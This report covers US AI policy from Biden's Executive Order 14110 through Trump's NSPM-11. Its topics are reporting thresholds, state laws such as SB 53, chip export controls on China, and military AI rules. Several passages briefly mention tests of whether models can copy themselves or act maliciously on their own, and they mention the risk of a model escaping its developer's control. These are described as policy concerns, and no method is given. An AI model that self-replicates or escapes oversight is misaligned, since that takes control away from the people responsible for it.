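Some Republican lawmakers and industry groups said Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its purpose. Congress passed it during the Korean War to secure military supplies, not to supervise commercial software. But the act's wording on information is broad, and collecting information is a milder use of the law than forcing companies to put government orders ahead of other customers. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the rule would build on the bureau's long history of surveying defense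 industries.

The case is weaker for some of the individual questions. Whether a model can copy itself has little to do with supplying the Pentagon. To connect the two, the Commerce Department had to argue that the defense industry must prepare for enemies who misuse AI. On that reasoning, the President could ask for safety information from almost any industry whose products an enemy might use. A permanent duty to report every quarter also goes further than an occasional survey. No court ruled on any of this before Trump revoked the order.

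Another objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the threshold as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and the proxy gets worse as training methods improve. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, yet V3 beat Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. The threshold also counted only training compute, but models such as OpenAI's o1 get better results by computing for longer when they answer a question.

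Training compute is a rough measure of risk, but that matters less when it only decides who files a report, and companies can calculate it in advance. If the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer has some extra paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, and for general models the order had no additional reporting requirement based on what a finished model could do. Biden told the Commerce Department to keep the thresholds up to date, but its 2024 proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

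The complaint that the order burdened innovation did most to end it. Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, and The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* cites concern about stifled innovation as the reason his team signaled the repeal. The available numbers do not support this complaint about the reporting rule. The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds, all with plenty of resources, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or some eight weeks of one employee's time.

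The department made this estimate itself, and it could ask companies about topics not listed in the rule. Critics also had some reason to expect more regulation, because the order told officials to work towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. But the order also supported innovation by seeking easier visas for AI experts and more computing power for researchers.

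Critics on the other side said the order did too little for civil rights and lacked force. Harris and Jaikaran list nine civil rights tasks with deadlines or specific results, and nearly all are guidance, reports, reviews or meetings. Biden only encouraged independent regulators to act, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders. The order also gave people who suffered discrimination no new right to sue.

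The order had more force where Biden controlled the work directly or could use an older law. M-24-10 required agencies to test and monitor AI that affected people's rights. The Department of Health and Human Services used the Affordable Care Act to require health care providers to take steps against discrimination by AI tools. These obligations still left most private uses of AI to existing law. The critics were also right that an executive order is easy to undo, and the next president soon revoked this one.

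### How Trump revoked the order

On the order's first anniversary, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, defended the agencies' work. He argued in Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (2024) that it would make no sense for either candidate to throw that work away after the election.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office. His Executive Order 14148 cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including this one. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025) lists the AI order between one on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Its opening section criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation but does not mention AI.

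Revoking an order does not automatically cancel what agencies did under it. Order 14148 therefore required two White House policy councils to review actions taken under all the revoked measures. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which dealt with AI alone. Its text (Federal Register, 2025) describes existing policies as barriers to innovation but gives no specific requirement as an example.

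Order 14179 required Trump's science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the national security adviser to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might conflict with the new policy of "global AI dominance." The agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memos, and the advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan for AI.

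### What lapsed and what lived on

The duty to report training runs, test results and clusters ended when Biden's order was revoked on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department was no longer under instructions to complete its two unfinished rules, and tasks not yet due lapsed. One of these was a security review of federal data that could help someone build a weapon, which agencies were supposed to finish two days later.

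The legal powers remained, so a president could bring back the reports without a new law. The Defense Production Act still allowed surveys of industry, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the national emergency over foreign hacking, which Biden had used for the cloud rule, was still in effect.

Other parts of the work continued in changed form. In April 2025 OMB replaced both memos with versions that put more weight on adopting AI quickly. Agencies kept their chief AI officers and still had to test "high-impact" systems and assess their effects. In May Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework for DNA screening. His July action plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main AI risk framework. The AI Safety Institute, which had been responsible for technical work under Biden's order, continued as CAISI.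 Carson's prediction held for some of the technical and administrative work, but not for the reporting requirement.

The 10²⁶ threshold is still used in state law. California's legislature first used it in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its threshold explicitly counts later fine-tuning, unlike the interim threshold in Biden's order. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model escaping the control of its developer or user, which is similar to the last example in Biden's definition. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold.

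SB 53 requires more public disclosure than Biden's order did. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Large developers that break the rules face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and a governor cannot revoke the law by executive order.

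## Keeping advanced chips from China and setting rules for military AI

Biden's controls on AI chips had a firmer legal basis than his reporting rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license for exports that could strengthen a foreign military or help a government abuse human rights. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security used this power to issue a series of rules between October 2022 and January 2025. Nvidia designed chips that fell just within the early rules' limits, and the bureau then tightened the limits.

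### The 2022 rule and Nvidia's A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first rule on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) said China was using advanced chips to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The rule also covered civilian buyers. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to remove the barriers between its technology companies and its armed forces, so a seller often cannot tell where a chip will end up.

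Companies needed a license to export a chip to China if it both had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The score is the chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Officials would refuse most applications.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

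312 × 16 = 4,992

The link on Nvidia's A100 chip ran at 600 gigabytes a second, so the rule covered it. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same performance score but needed no license because its link ran at only 400 gigabytes a second. Link speed matters because developers split a large training run across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A slower link leaves chips waiting, but good software can recover some of the lost time. Nvidia later made the same change to its H100 and sold the result in China as the H800.

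The bureau also claimed authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, software or tools, such as those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan. The rule required licenses for the machines that make advanced chips, and for Americans who help Chinese factories produce those chips.

### The 2023 revision

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the first rule could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it covered.

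The bureau also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, so that buyers couldn't combine many small chips to get the power of the banned ones. A data center chip scoring at least 1,600 now came under the strictest controls if its density was 5.92 or more. Companies could sell some weaker chips to China after giving 25 days' notice, unless officials objected.

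Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the weaker band began. A chip scoring between 1,600 and 2,400 could still fall into that band if its density was at least 3.2, but the H20's was about 2.9.

| Chip | Score | Link, gigabytes a second | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
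| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

Chinese companies had also bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and used data centers abroad. The bureau extended the controls to Chinese companies' operations outside China and to dozens of other countries, though it would usually approve sales to most of those countries. Chinese companies could still rent computing power overseas, but the bureau asked for comments on how it might regulate cloud providers.

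Companies complained that the rules were too complex and that foreign competitors would take the business that American suppliers lost. Some wanted more time to prepare. The bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

### Memory chips and the diffusion rule

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. On 2 December 2024 the bureau restricted sales of this memory to China, which made it harder for Chinese companies to build complete AI chips even when they had the processors. The bureau also described China's efforts to fund its own makers of chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

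The Commerce Department put controls on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 organizations to its Entity List of restricted foreign buyers (Morgan Lewis, *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024). China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Holland & Knight (2024).

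Biden's broadest chip rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of 13 January 2025, covered most of the world. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and France, were exempt from the limits. About 120 countries had caps, while China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries could not buy advanced chips.

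Officials would normally approve licenses for a middle-tier country until it reached its cap, which for most was about 50,000 H100s over three years, and refuse them after that. Small orders did not count towards the cap. Under this exemption, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) allows each customer chips with a combined performance score of 26.9 million a year. That is about 1,700 H100s, which score about 15,824 each.

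A large cloud company could get a single approval to build data centers around the world instead of separate licenses. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), it then had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one other country. An American company also had to keep half of its controlled chips in the United States.

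The rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. It covered closed models, whose weights are not published, if their training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used in Executive Order 14110. Companies based in the United States or allied countries could still store their weights in most of the world if they met security conditions. Models with published weights were exempt. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, since requiring a license to export them would achieve little when anyone could download something better.

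### Whether the controls worked

Smugglers got many chips into China despite the export controls. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hard for outsiders to measure.

Stockpiling was legal and probably mattered as much. Chinese companies ordered billions of dollars' worth of A800 and H800 chips before the 2023 rule, and bought up high-bandwidth memory before the 2024 rule. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, also obtained large numbers of processors from TSMC through an intermediary.

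DeepSeek's cheaply trained V3 model, the most famous case against the controls, is much better evidence of a gap in the 2022 rule than of China's ability to manage without American chips. The company says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to get around that rule and could sell in China until the autumn of 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

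The controls on chipmaking equipment seem to have had a stronger effect. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the bureau under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions.

Critics say the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and the Chinese government a reason to subsidize it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to about 50% in four years. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that one of its models was already serving substantial live traffic on Huawei's newest chips.

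China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, however, so it would have tried to replace Nvidia even without the export controls. The controls probably sped up that effort by guaranteeing Huawei customers, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment limited what Huawei could make for them. Nvidia lost sales in China, but demand elsewhere more than made up for them, and its total revenue more than doubled in the year to January 2025.

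The controls probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have had. They did less to hold back its models, which in late 2026 were only months behind the best American ones.

### What Trump kept and what he sold

The diffusion rule never took effect. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that the department also promised a replacement. The department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). It also warned companies that day against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

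Trump was at first stricter than Biden on chip sales to China. In April 2025 his administration required a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip there, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. He reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the U.S. government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 Trump went much further, saying Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times Biden's limit and almost seven times the H20's score. In January 2026 the bureau put the policy into a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips scoring below 21,000, subject to conditions on testing, volume and customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained under the presumption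 of denial. Trump had therefore kept the structure of Biden's 2022 and 2023 controls but raised the performance level of the chips China might be allowed to buy.

### NSM-25 and its testing tasks

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which dealt with the government's own use of AI as well as foreign threats. Its three aims are to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security with suitable safeguards, and to build international rules for AI.

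Biden divided the testing of companies' models among several agencies:

- **AI Safety Institute:** It led voluntary, unclassified tests before release. Within 180 days it was to test at least two leading models, if companies cooperated, for help with hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It was also to test whether they could act maliciously by themselves or automate the building of other dangerous models.
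- **National Security Agency (NSA):** It had 120 days to develop fast classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks.
- **Energy Department:** It had 120 days to develop tests for nuclear and radiological dangers, and 180 days to complete the first evaluations. Its staff were to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out hidden abilities.

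Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days. This let the institute deal openly with companies while people with security clearances handled the nuclear secrets.

To protect American AI from theft, Biden told intelligence officials to focus more on foreign spying on AI companies and to find weak points in the companies' supply chains. The committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would expose training methods or model weights. NSM-25 also called for faster permits for AI infrastructure. In January 2025, Biden followed it with Executive Order 14141, which opened federal land to AI data centers. Trump revoked the order that July.

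Biden had little time to carry any of this out. Only two deadlines in the public text fell before he left office, and both were for setting up groups of officials. The 120-day deadlines fell in February 2025, when Trump was president.

### Banned uses, high-impact uses and nuclear weapons

A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set the rules for agencies' own use of AI, including nine prohibitions. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, to suppress free speech unlawfully, to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on a person's asylum claim. They could use it to estimate civilian casualties before an attack only with rigorous testing and trained human oversight.

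The last prohibition was on removing a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It did not ban AI from early-warning systems, and a person who trusts a faulty warning too readily could still pass the error on.

High-impact uses were legal but needed safeguards. They included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, labeling someone a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that rewrites its own code without supervision. Before using AI in these ways, an agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks, check the data, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators not to trust it blindly. Where practicable, someone outside the development team had to evaluate it. Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Pentagon policy,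 Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons.

At a meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together. They did not define human control or set up inspections. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that even highly intrusive inspections would struggle to verify limits on AI in nuclear systems, since inspectors would need to know what the software does. The statement was still useful as a public standard, and neither government had to reveal a secret to agree to it.

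### The criticisms of NSM-25

Civil liberties groups objected that agencies would largely police themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted stronger independent oversight and more transparency. The wording supports some of this criticism. Several prohibitions cover only conduct that is already unlawful, or decisions based "solely" on one kind of data, and agencies could waive the safeguards for high-impact uses. But an agency's chief AI officer had to issue each waiver in writing and review it every year, Breaking Defense (2024) reported. Agencies also had to keep inventories of their high-impact uses and protect whistleblowers.

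People who wanted faster adoption complained about the paperwork. Trump later said that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations had kept the best technology from the armed forces. Jake Sullivan had answered this argument when he presented NSM-25, saying that uncertainty makes officials cautious, so clear rules would help them adopt AI faster. NSM-25 also required agencies to speed up purchasing and make it easier for new companies to compete. The agencies had only a few months under Biden to apply the rules, which was too short to show whether Sullivan was right.

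### NSPM-11 replaces NSM-25

Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) puts adoption first among its four "pillars," ahead of adapting commercial technology, assurance that systems work, and accountability. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from governance first to speed first.

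| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of companies' models for public dangers | AI Safety Institute, NSA and Energy Department | No such program; CAISI tests under separate agreements |
| Tests of systems the government uses | Each agency, following the framework | Pentagon, NSA and intelligence chiefs write standard methods |
| Who is accountable | Agency heads, supported by chief AI officers and governance boards | Commanders and agency heads |
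| Suppliers' power over their systems | No general rule | Suppliers must not be able to block, disable or secretly change them |
| Banned uses | Nine specific prohibitions | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Nuclear decisions | A human must stay in the loop | Not mentioned in the public text |

Under a new rule in NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the policy, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The rule followed a dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products.

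The government has a good reason for this rule, since a supplier that could switch off a system in wartime would have unelected power over military operations. But a company's restrictions can also prevent abuse, especially where the law is unclear or a use is secret. The text prohibits a supplier from being able to "prevent use" of a system, but leaves unclear whether a model trained to refuse certain requests would break that rule.

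The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accused the administration of paying only lip service to constitutional rights. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president had defended the work done under Executive Order 14110, was more favorable. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed updated military policies and more technical staff, both priorities of the group.

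Some safeguards remain. The Constitution and privacy laws still apply, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to test their systems and make sure people can monitor and correct them. Congress endorsed human control over the execution of nuclear orders in its defense policy act of December 2024. Trump cannot rescind the act, but the provision is only a statement of policy.

NSPM-11 required an updated Directive 3000.09 and a new policy on AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026. Officials were to keep that policy as close as appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies, which still require testing and impact assessments for high-impact AI. A classified annex was due by the same date, so the public cannot see all the limits that now apply.
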